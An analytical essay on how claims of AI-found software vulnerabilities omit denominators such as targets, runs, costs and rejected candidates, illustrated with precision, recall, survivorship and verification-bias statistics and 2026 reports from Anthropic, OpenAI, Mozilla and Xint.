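# Missing denominators and selective reporting in claims of AI-found software vulnerabilities

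## What a bug count leaves out

Companies that build AI models, and researchers who test them, often sum up how good a system is at finding security flaws with a single count of the vulnerabilities it found in software that people use. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit to do something the program should not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. To judge a system by such a count, a reader also needs a denominator, which is a total to compare the count with. It might be the number of programs the team scanned, the number of attempts it made, the money it spent, the number of suspected flaws the system flagged, or the number of reports the team sent out.

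Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave about 50 organisations early access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, about a month into the project, reports that the company and these partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. For that total, it gives no number of programs searched, runs made, dollars spent or candidates rejected, and it does not identify who confirmed the finds. One partner, the network company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with a "false positive rate" that its team considered better than that of human testers. Anthropic gave neither the rate nor its definition. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published four days earlier, reports that the company had used the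 model on more than fifty of its repositories (stores of source code). If all 2,000 bugs came from those, the average was fewer than 40 per repository.

Anthropic had a reason to hold back information about its partners' flaws, since most had no fix yet and describing them would have helped attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details of the bugs but a much weaker reason to withhold totals, because an attacker learns almost nothing from the number of runs that found nothing. In the same post, Anthropic disclosed far more about its own scan of open-source software, including that it covered more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 candidates.

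### From target to fix

One example of a real flaw is in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table's entries can't exceed 65,535, and FFmpeg uses that value to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. The slice counter has no such limit, so an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which has the same number as the "unassigned" mark. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour and writes outside its proper memory.

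*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found this flaw after fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until it crashes) and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years. It also reports that the flaw is not critical and that an attacker would struggle to exploit it. A bug count still gives it the same weight as the flaw the model found in the encryption library wolfSSL, even though the wolfSSL flaw would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

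Carlini and colleagues use a fairly simple search procedure. They put a program and its source code into a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and start an agent there, a copy of the model that can run commands on its own. A short paragraph of instructions asks the agent to find a security vulnerability. To stop hundreds of agents from finding the same bug, the team gives each one a different file to focus on. The model has already rated the files from 1 (nothing here could go wrong) to 5 (for example, code that reads raw data from the internet), and the team starts with the highest-rated files. The agent reads the code, guesses where it might break and runs the program to test the guess. It then either answers that there is no bug or submits a report with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The team gives the report to a final agent and asks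 it whether the bug is real and interesting.

From here on, a target is the project or file being searched, and a run is one agent's attempt from start to stop. A candidate is a suspected vulnerability that a run has produced but nobody has checked yet.

Human review begins at triage, when Anthropic passes candidates to outside security firms. The firms try to reproduce each one, judge whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer, the person responsible for the software. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them (Anthropic, 2026). The maintainer may then reject the report, recognise a bug they already knew about, or agree that the bug is real but decline to fix it because no attacker could plausibly reach it. If they fix it, they may or may not publish a security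 advisory.

A headline count can come from any of these stages, and the usual terms do little to show which one. When Anthropic wrote in May that it had "disclosed" 1,596 vulnerabilities, many readers could have thought it had made them public. A post at Openwall (2026), a site about open-source security, pointed out that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers.

*A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI's account of its search through the Linux kernel in autumn 2026, gives a headline figure of 948 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents produced 2,308 candidates and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then wrote 1,169 exploits, working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The count fell to 948 when OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw. Business Today's *An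 AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. OpenAI could have used any of these five numbers as its headline. The agents' own tally was also sometimes wrong. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had worked through a different flaw from the one assigned.

### Five denominators

A reader needs the number of targets to know whether the finds are typical. A hundred vulnerabilities in a hundred projects is a very different result from a hundred in ten thousand. The number of targets is also easy to get wrong. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic pointed its model at 281 open-source projects, but that was the number of projects that had received reports. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000, so the error inflates the number of candidates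 per project by a factor of at least 3.5. The share of each target examined matters too. OpenAI's agents audited only about 7% of the Linux code, the security-relevant part that ordinary users can reach.

The number of runs helps show how much searching each find took. Carlini and colleagues' best-known example is a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. Their agents found it during a campaign of a thousand runs. Because the agents were working on different files, estimating the chance of finding the flaw would require the number of runs spent on the file that contained it, rather than the total for the campaign.

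Spending shows what a find costs, provided that it includes the failures. The OpenBSD runs cost under $20,000 in all and produced several dozen other findings, while the run that hit on the famous flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues themselves warn that the $50 makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and arrive at no more than $417 to $833 per finding. That is still only the cost of the search. Their fuller formula adds the people who check the output:

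$$\text{cost per confirmed finding} = \frac{\text{cost of search} + \text{cost of checking}}{\text{candidates} \times \text{share confirmed}}$$

Readers need the number of candidates to judge the system's raw output. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" of Mythos Preview's successes. They pointed to similar models that detect nearly every real bug but also raise plausible alarms about correct code. They argued that nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output.

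Developers send maintainers only some of the findings their systems produce. The number of reports sent matters most to maintainers, who have to read them. A developer with a strict filter and a large triage budget can send a few excellent reports from a system whose raw output is mostly wrong.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the system's alarms that prove real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the system finds. People regularly mix up the two terms.

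$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ (true positives) is the number of real flaws that the system flagged, $FP$ (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number of real flaws that it missed. Suppose a test set has 1,000 files, 50 of which contain one flaw each. The system flags 60 files, and 40 of those contain a flaw. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

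Calculating recall, the share of existing flaws that a tool finds, requires knowing the total number of flaws, so in practice recall figures come from benchmarks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives a recall of 40.3% for an OpenAI model on a test of breaking into websites. In real software nobody knows the number of missed flaws ($FN$), so ten genuine finds could be all of a program's flaws or 1% of them.

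Anthropic uses "true positive rate" to mean precision. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate as the share of findings reviewed by the security firms that the firms confirmed as real, which was 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376) on 2 November 2026. In statistics the term means recall, so a statistician who saw the figure without the definition would conclude that the models miss about 6% of the vulnerabilities in the code they scan, which nobody has claimed or could know. The figure also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will not fix. Anthropic explains that it relies on the firms for the count and learns of the maintainer's decision only later. It considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, though a slow one.

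"False positive rate" has the same problem. In statistics, it is the share of clean items that the system wrongly flags. In the test set above, that is 20 of the 950 clean files, or 2.1%. Vendors usually mean the share of alarms that were wrong, which is one minus precision. Here that is 20 of 60, or 33%, about sixteen times the first rate for the same results. A claim like the one about Cloudflare, which gives no number or definition, could refer to either rate.

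### One campaign, several success rates

A hypothetical campaign shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result. A team picks 200 open-source projects and runs the system ten times on each, for a total of 2,000 runs and $40,000 in model fees. The system reports no bug in 1,500 runs and one candidate bug in each of the other 500. After removing duplicates, the team has 400 distinct candidates.

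The team can afford to have a security firm check 200 of them, so it sends the ones that look most serious. The firm confirms 160 as real. Twenty of these are already fixed in the newest version of the software, so the team reports the other 140. Maintainers accept 84 as vulnerabilities, spread over 40 projects. They classify 28 as ordinary bugs and 14 as duplicates of other people's reports, and reject the remaining 14. By the time the team publishes, maintainers have fixed 42 of the 84 vulnerabilities.

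| What the reader wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the firm confirm what it checked? | 160 of 200 candidates | 80% |
| How often did maintainers accept a report as a vulnerability? | 84 of 140 reports | 60% |
| How many reports had led to a security fix? | 42 of 140 reports | 30% |
| How many candidates have become accepted vulnerabilities so far? | 84 of 400 candidates | 21% |
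| How many projects had at least one accepted vulnerability? | 40 of 200 projects | 20% |
| How much did a run yield? | 84 vulnerabilities in 2,000 runs | 4.2 per 100 runs |

Every row is correct. The 21% is a minimum, because nobody has looked at the other 200 candidates. The firm's 80% applies only to the hand-picked half it reviewed. The rate for the other half may be higher or lower, so the 80% can't be applied to all 400 candidates to claim 320 vulnerabilities. The table omits recall because nothing in the campaign shows how many flaws the 200 projects contain.

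The reported cost varies just as much. The model fees are $100 per candidate, or $476 per accepted vulnerability. For a rough estimate of their own, Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. At two hours and $150 an hour, the firm's work on 200 candidates adds $60,000, more than the search itself, and raises the cost of each accepted vulnerability to about $1,190. The team could truthfully advertise 400 candidates at $100 each with an 80% "true positive rate", while a critic could truthfully say that four in five projects produced no accepted vulnerability and that each accepted vulnerability cost nearly $1,200.

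Carlini and colleagues write that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, and that all 112 were true positives. Pesoli and colleagues calculate a success rate of 19.6% for the same reports, because Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Counting only the 14 that Mozilla rated as high severity gives a rate of 12.5%.

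The figures are compatible because a "true positive" here was most likely a real memory error, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic had tested for these errors with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it should not. Mozilla's staff had to work through about five reports for each one they accepted as a vulnerability.

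## How leaving out failures distorts the result

Readers could calculate two success rates for the Firefox reports only because Anthropic had published how many reports it sent. When a developer leaves out its failures, readers can't calculate a success rate, and the successes alone usually make the system look better than it is.

### Empty projects

Suppose a system scans 1,000 projects and finds an average of 0.2 vulnerabilities in each, scattered at random. The finds per project then follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, and the chance that a project has none is $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. About 819 projects come up empty, and the other 181 hold all 200 finds. If the team mentions only those 181, its average rises from 0.2 to 1.1:

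$$\frac{0.2}{1 - e^{-0.2}} \approx 1.10$$

The inflated figure also hardly depends on how good the system is. For a system that finds a tenth as many vulnerabilities, 0.02 per project, the same method would give a figure of 1.01.

Statisticians call this survivorship bias and usually illustrate it with the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who advised the American military during the Second World War. The military could count bullet holes only on planes that returned, so Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, starts from the number of planes sent out. In his example, 400 planes leave and 380 return, 320 without a hit and 60 with one to five hits each. He assumes that enemy fire brought down the other 20 and that every hit is equally dangerous.

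Let $q$ be the chance that a plane survives a hit. Only a fraction $q^2$ of planes survive two hits, so each plane that returns with two stands for $1/q^2$ planes that would have taken two hits if the bullets had been harmless. Adding up all the planes that were hit gives 400 − 320 = 80:

$$\frac{32}{q} + \frac{20}{q^2} + \frac{4}{q^3} + \frac{2}{q^4} + \frac{2}{q^5} = 80$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.85$, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time. An analyst who knew only about the 380 returning planes would put 60 on the right-hand side, get $q = 1$, and conclude that hits never bring down a plane.

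In the popular story, the military wants to armour the parts with the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in Wald's memoranda. He later learned that Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis had confirmed that the military leaned towards protecting the most-hit parts.

In science, the omitted failures are unpublished studies. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which no effect that researchers look for is real. By the usual standard of significance, 5% of their studies would still come out positive by chance. Journals would publish those, and the other 95% would stay in file drawers.

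Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton cite a 1975 survey of psychologists in which 41% of authors said they would submit a study for publication if the first full test supported their hypothesis, and 5% if it did not. Suppose security teams submitted results at the same rates after running 1,000 scans, of which 100 found something. They would submit 41 successes and 45 failures, so a true success rate of 10% would look like 48%. Nobody has shown that security teams behave like those psychologists. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of security-testing research, describes a bias towards positive results as likely in its field but doesn't measure it.

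### Failed runs

A developer can also leave out the failed runs on a target where a later run succeeded. If each run has a probability $p$ of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, then all $k$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one find is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each run has a 1% chance of finding the flaw ($p$ = 1%), 100 runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and 300 runs have a 95% chance. The statement "The model found this flaw" is true whether the system needed one run or 100, even though 100 runs cost a hundred times as much. Results vary between identical scans. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test on known flaws, 62% of the successes appeared in some but not all of four passes.

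The formula holds for a single target, but across many targets of unequal difficulty, extra runs help much less than the average $p$ suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts by a family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems had such a small $p$ that they stayed unsolved after a very large number of attempts.

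*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains how many runs it takes to reduce the share of flaws missed. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in any target, about 69 more runs per target halve the share missed, and another 69 halve it again. If the share missed instead falls as a power law in the number of runs, each halving multiplies the total number of runs by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.5, that factor is four, so a team that has made 100 runs per target needs 400 in total to halve the share missed and 1,600 to halve it again.

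Putting an average $p$ into the formula therefore overestimates the success rate, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves for any mix of difficulties and more than one run. Suppose the system has a 2% chance of success per run on half of the targets and no chance on the rest. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 63% of targets after 100 runs. The true figure is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many runs are made. The same preprint shows that a limited number of runs generally can't distinguish an impossible target from a very hard one.

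Runs may also fail for the same reason. If a faulty setup prevents the program from starting, a hundred runs in that setup reveal little more than one would.

### Unchecked candidates

Suppose a team has 10,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Reviewers check the 500 most promising and judge 450 of them, or 90%, to be real. If 30% of the other 9,500 are also real, the total is 450 plus 2,850, or 3,300. Applying the 90% rate to all 10,000 candidates would instead give 9,000.

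The unreported findings could easily include a much smaller share of real vulnerabilities than the reported ones, even if the same reviewers checked both. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example of a checker that accepts 90% of correct conclusions and 1% of wrong ones. If it examines 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are real, it accepts 90 real ones and 99 false ones, so only 48% of what it accepts is real. If 5,000 of the candidates were real, the same checker would accept 4,500 real ones and 50 false ones, so 99% of what it accepted would be real.

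Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades. When screening for prostate cancer, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of a certain protein is above a threshold. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out, this leaves little information about cancer in the men below it. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, call the resulting error partial verification bias. Leaving out the unchecked patients makes a test's recall look too high, because most of the cancers it missed are among them. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%.

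*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a common correction, devised by Begg and Greenes, that applies the disease rates among checked patients to unchecked patients with the same test results. A security team could do something similar by grouping candidates by the model's confidence rating. It would need to have checked some candidates in every group, and those candidates would have to be typical of their group. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that no one can tell from the data alone why some cases went unchecked, so a reader has to know how the team chose which candidates to check.

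Without that knowledge, a reader can still work out limits. In the example, reviewers confirmed that 450 candidates are real. If none of the 9,500 unchecked candidates are real, the total is 450, and if all of them are, it is 9,950. The precision of the whole batch is therefore between 4.5% and 99.5%. That range is too wide to be useful for most purposes, but it depends only on the reviewers being right about the candidates they checked.

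Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used such limits early in the pandemic. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so its test results alone barely narrowed the possible infection rate. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since doctors mostly tested those with symptoms or known contacts. Combined with a plausible range for test accuracy, this put the rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. The same assumption would lower the maximum in the bug example from 9,950 to 9,000, so the tempting estimate of 9,000 is the best case, and a reader has no reason to treat it as the most likely one.

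Even that maximum depends on how the team chose its candidates. If it picked the ones most likely to be real, the rest probably include a smaller share of real vulnerabilities. If it picked the ones that would do the most damage, the rest might include a larger share, because a claim of serious damage can be harder to get right than a modest one.

A small random check would help far more than a longer argument about the selection. If the team drew 200 of the 9,500 at random and found 60 real, the estimated total would be about 3,300, give or take 600 at 95% confidence. The team would also need to keep good records. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gives no accuracy estimate from its human spot checks because the records didn't show exactly which cases people had checked or what they had decided.

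### Picking the example and the moment to stop

The best result from a large campaign is partly luck. Suppose a team runs a system ten times on each of 20 projects, and every run has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, whatever the project. There is a 62% chance that at least one project will have six or more successful runs. If the team reports only that project, it can truthfully state a success rate of 60% or more, which is at least twice the real rate. Another ten runs on the same project would probably give a rate closer to 30%.

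Schneier and Lie criticized this kind of selection as a "highlight reel". Pesoli and colleagues add that a bug's age, which such stories often mention, is a poor measure of quality. A 20-year-old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, and someone may have known about it all along without reporting it.

A team can also mislead readers by stopping at its first find. If many teams each use a system with a 10% chance of success per run and stop this way, one team in ten will succeed on its first run and can report a 100% success rate. The average of all the teams' reported rates will be 26%, even though no team has hidden a run. Dividing all the finds by all the runs gives about 10%, but only if the teams that have not yet found anything publish their runs too.

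Testers can validly stop early if they fix the stopping rule in advance and account for it when calculating the result. In sequential analysis, which Wald developed during the war, an inspector uses such a rule to decide after each result whether to continue.

### When a scan finds nothing

Failures also need a denominator. If a system finds nothing in $n$ targets, its true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $r$ reasonably compatible with that result is the one that would produce $n$ failures in a row only 5% of the time:

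$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which works well once $n$ is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to caution surgeons who claimed that keyhole operations had no serious complications. No patient in the published series they examined lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury, but the results were compatible with a risk of anywhere from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

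If a system finds no vulnerabilities in 100 projects, its success rate on similar projects could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If it finds none in 1,000, the limit falls to 0.3%. These limits describe how often the system finds flaws, not how many the projects contain. The same calculation applies to repeated runs on one target. After 100 failed runs, the chance of success per run could still be about 3%, and at that rate another 100 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

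The rule also assumes that the system examined all $n$ targets. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of the software that runs models on code and collects their answers, found several tools that record errors as clean results. One takes any reply that doesn't begin with "TRUE" to mean the code is safe, and another turns a reply it can't parse into an empty list of findings. If 40 of the 100 scans failed this way, $n$ is 60 and the upper limit rises from 3% to 5%.

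One objection to using the rule for decisions is that a cautious upper limit can backfire in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this argument and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known. Someone who treated the 3% as an estimate would expect 30 finds in the next 1,000 projects, although the evidence is equally compatible with none.

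### What one real find proves

A developer could reply that much of this doesn't matter. If a model has found a real, previously unknown flaw in a well-tested program, then it can find such flaws, however many runs failed, and an attacker may need only one flaw.

A positive result in psychology may be a fluke, so a file drawer full of unpublished failures, as Rosenthal described, is a reason to doubt it. A software flaw is different when there is a proof of concept that crashes the program, because anyone with the same version can run it again. If it still works, 999 failed attempts by the model are no reason to doubt the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues accept that a report with only candidate counts and a few examples can demonstrate capability. A hundred distinct, confirmed finds prove a little more, because the software must have contained at least a hundred flaws.

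Proof that a system can find vulnerabilities depends on what help it had. Pesoli and colleagues argue that finding a known bug after being pointed to the right part of the code is a different achievement from finding it in an unguided search of a large codebase. The developer therefore has to describe the set-up even when claiming only that the capability exists.

The second half of the reply is weaker because an attacker who needs only one success still has to pay for the failures before it. At $20 a run, roughly the upper limit for the average in the OpenBSD campaign, finding a flaw costs an average of $2,000 if the system has a 1% chance per run, and $200,000 if it has a 0.01% chance. Both systems could eventually produce the same announcement. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers choose the cheapest reliable route, and that stolen passwords or a deceptive email may be cheaper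 than searching for a new flaw. In the example with 1,000 projects, the model found something in 18% of them. That is alarming if attackers will accept any victim, but much less so if, like many, they want to get into one particular system.

A confirmed vulnerability shows that a system can find one, and for some decisions that is enough. For example, a maintainer should fix a serious flaw whether the model took one run or ten thousand to find it. But a confirmed find doesn't show how often the system succeeds or how much each success costs, because both calculations must include the failed runs.

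Comparisons between systems should include the number of projects tested, since finding 50 vulnerabilities in 100 projects is a better result than finding 100 in 1,000. Leaving that number out also distorts trends. If a developer's model finds 50 vulnerabilities in 100 projects in spring and 100 in 400 projects in autumn, the developer can announce that its finds have doubled, although the number per project has halved.

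## What developers' announcements state and omit

Developers' announcements of AI-found vulnerabilities resemble medical case reports, which describe something unusual that happened to one or a few patients. Some announcements omit far fewer relevant numbers than others.

Five announcements from 2026 show how these reports vary. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla later ran its own search of Firefox with Mythos Preview, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the resulting count of 271 bugs. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* introduces a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in customers' code. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) explains how the makers of Xint, another such tool, arrived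 at its error rate. In the fifth, Carlini and colleagues claimed "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April.

In the table, a dash means that the developer gives no figure.

| Announcement | Targets | Runs | Spending on the search | Candidates | Rejected | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Asher and colleagues: 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox | nearly 6,000 files | – | – | 112 reports | 90 not classed as vulnerabilities | Mozilla |
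| Mozilla: 271 bugs in Firefox 150 | one browser | – | – | – | – | Mozilla |
| OpenAI: 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings | 1.2 million commits | – | – | 11,353, without lower severities | – | – |
| Leano: 14 critical vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 600,000 lines of code | one scan | – | 411 | 3 of 17 tested | Xint's own researcher |
| Carlini and colleagues: "thousands" of high or critical severity | – | for single projects only | for single projects only | "thousands" | – | outside contractors, for 198 reports |

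The biggest gaps are in the columns for runs and spending. Ben Asher and colleagues mention about $4,000, which Anthropic spent after finding the 22 vulnerabilities, on several hundred attempts to turn the reported bugs into working attacks. Two attempts succeeded. Ben Asher and colleagues also say that finding a bug costs an order of magnitude less than exploiting one, but they don't give the search costs behind that comparison.

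Carlini and colleagues give runs and costs for a few projects besides OpenBSD, such as several hundred runs on FFmpeg for roughly $10,000. They also report that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that let an attacker write outside the proper memory, many of which could be triggered remotely, but that the model couldn't exploit any of them. They give no such figures for the "thousands" as a whole.

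Even with these gaps, Mozilla's 271 fixes set a minimum for the number of bugs in Firefox. An announcement can also support a comparison between models if the developer keeps the test the same. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public fuzzing programme. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, about one for every twelve runs. It took complete control of the program on ten targets, or about one run in 700. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, one on the third and none higher. Anthropic graded the crashes itself, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many were new vulnerabilities. But every model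 had the same targets and the same number of tries, which readers can't assume when they compare two headline counts.

### The Firefox counts

Firefox is the best-documented case, because both the AI developer and the software's owner have published figures. Ben Asher and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 took twenty minutes to report its first flaw, which was in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Three Anthropic researchers checked the flaw, and the team then filed a report. By then, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

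Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its crashes in bulk without checking each one, even if nobody was sure they mattered for security. This is probably a large part of why Pesoli and colleagues calculated a success rate of only 19.6% for the 112 reports. If Anthropic had filtered the crashes first, it would have sent fewer reports and achieved a higher rate with the same model. Most of the 112 were also worth fixing, since Mozilla had fixed most of them by the next release.

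Ben Asher and colleagues point out that the 14 high-severity finds equal almost a fifth of all high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025. This compares two weeks of searching with a year of fixes, but two weeks is a poor measure of effort when any number of agents can work in parallel. The number of files is a more useful denominator, and gives about one accepted vulnerability per 270 files.

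Mozilla reports that the 271 bugs from the later search were among the 423 security bugs it fixed in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111. They found roughly a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview but fixed them in other releases. They found another third with other AI models and the rest by methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the 423, or 73%. In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month.

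That 73% is the model's share of Mozilla's fixes. It doesn't measure how often the model was right or how many attempts it took to find each bug. Mozilla ran many jobs in parallel, each on one file, but doesn't say how many. Its system also has to build a test case that reproduces each suspected bug. This removes many false alarms before a human sees them, but Mozilla doesn't say how many. The costs also leave out the more than 100 people who contributed code to the effort.

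Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases the "high" rating on symptoms, such as a report from AddressSanitizer that the program used memory it had already released, and generally doesn't try to build an attack. Its engineers assume that someone could exploit such a bug with enough effort. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix, but a high rating doesn't mean that the bug alone is enough to take over a browser, and most attackers would need to combine several.

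Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* compares the 271 with the number of bugs found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 and reports a more than tenfold increase. But between the two searches, Mozilla had built its own search system on top of its fuzzing equipment and spent weeks refining it. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better techniques. It had also used Opus 4.6 in that system and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. It doesn't give the number, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the new model.

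### Large scans and small checks

OpenAI's denominator is by far the largest of the five. In 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a program's code) in its test customers' repositories. OpenAI reports that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of them and cites this as evidence that the tool finds serious problems while limiting noise for reviewers. But the percentage would be the same even if all 792 critical findings were wrong, because it measures only how often the tool reports a critical issue.

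Commits are a very small unit, so any rate per commit looks low. A customer would care more about the number of findings per repository, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of repositories. If there were 1,000, they averaged about eleven findings of high or critical severity each, compared with about one each if there were 10,000.

OpenAI mentions errors only to report improvements. It says false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial period but doesn't disclose the starting rates. A fall from 80% to just under 40% would fit, as would one from 10% to just under 5%, but in the first case reviewers would still discard almost two in every five alarms. The nearest thing to outside confirmation is 14 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. These came from OpenAI's separate work on open-source projects it relies on, so dividing 14 by the 11,353 findings would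 be meaningless.

Leano complains about such omissions and wants developers to state how many vulnerabilities their model flagged as severe, how much work went into checking them, and how many proved false. He provides all three for Xint, but Anthropic did not provide all three when it repeated Cloudflare's claim of a better-than-human error rate for 2,000 bugs.

Xint claims that its tool's false positive rate, the share of alarms that are wrong, is below 25%. The company says its researchers try to trigger each finding that the tool rated moderate to high severity, which usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. They count the findings they can trigger as true positives and the rest as false.

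In the OpenSSL scan, however, they tested only the 17 findings rated critical, out of 411. They could trigger 14, so the error rate was 3 out of 17, or 18%. With the other 394 findings unchecked, the number of real vulnerabilities among the 411 could be anywhere from 14 to 408. Leano concedes that errors may be more or less common at other severities, but argues that defenders and attackers both care most about the severe findings. That is a fair reason for checking those first, but it would not justify calling 18% the tool's error rate without saying that it covers only critical findings.

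Even for the severe findings, a sample of 17 is so small that the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 41%, at 95% confidence. Leano also reports 4 errors among 21 findings in the document program Ghostscript and 6 among 27 in the database Postgres. Together the three scans have 13 errors in 65 findings, or 20%, with a range of roughly 12% to 31%, so the true rate could be above the advertised 25%. The Postgres scan produced a winning competition entry, and a company is more likely to write about a scan that won than one that didn't.

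The test can also wrongly dismiss real bugs, because failing to trigger a bug in twenty minutes doesn't prove that it is harmless. Leano himself warns that counting only reproducible bugs would miss some that deserve fixing, so some of the 13 "errors" may be real bugs.

### From 500 to "thousands"

In February, two months before the Mythos Preview claim, Anthropic announced that it had "found and validated" more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software with Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) adds that either a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated each one. Other people could check very few of them. A post on an Openwall mailing list identified the fixes for three bugs that Anthropic had named and noted that the bugs seemed to have no CVEs. The Ghostscript developers had written a fix for one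 of the three but had not yet released it.

April's "thousands" are not directly comparable to February's 500, because the 500 had been checked and most of the thousands had not. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but human reviewers had gone through only 198 reports. The rest were mostly candidates. Near the start of the post, they call the findings "vulnerabilities" and report that over 99% have no patch yet. Further on, they call them "potential vulnerabilities" and report that fewer than 1% have been patched.

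Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of the 198 reports, or about 176, and were within one level for 98%. The 89% measures agreement about how bad a bug is, though many readers took it for the share of reports that were real. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of the 198 the contractors rejected as false. If the contractors counted a false report as a disagreement of more than one level, at most about four were false. If they left out false reports before comparing ratings, there could have been any number.

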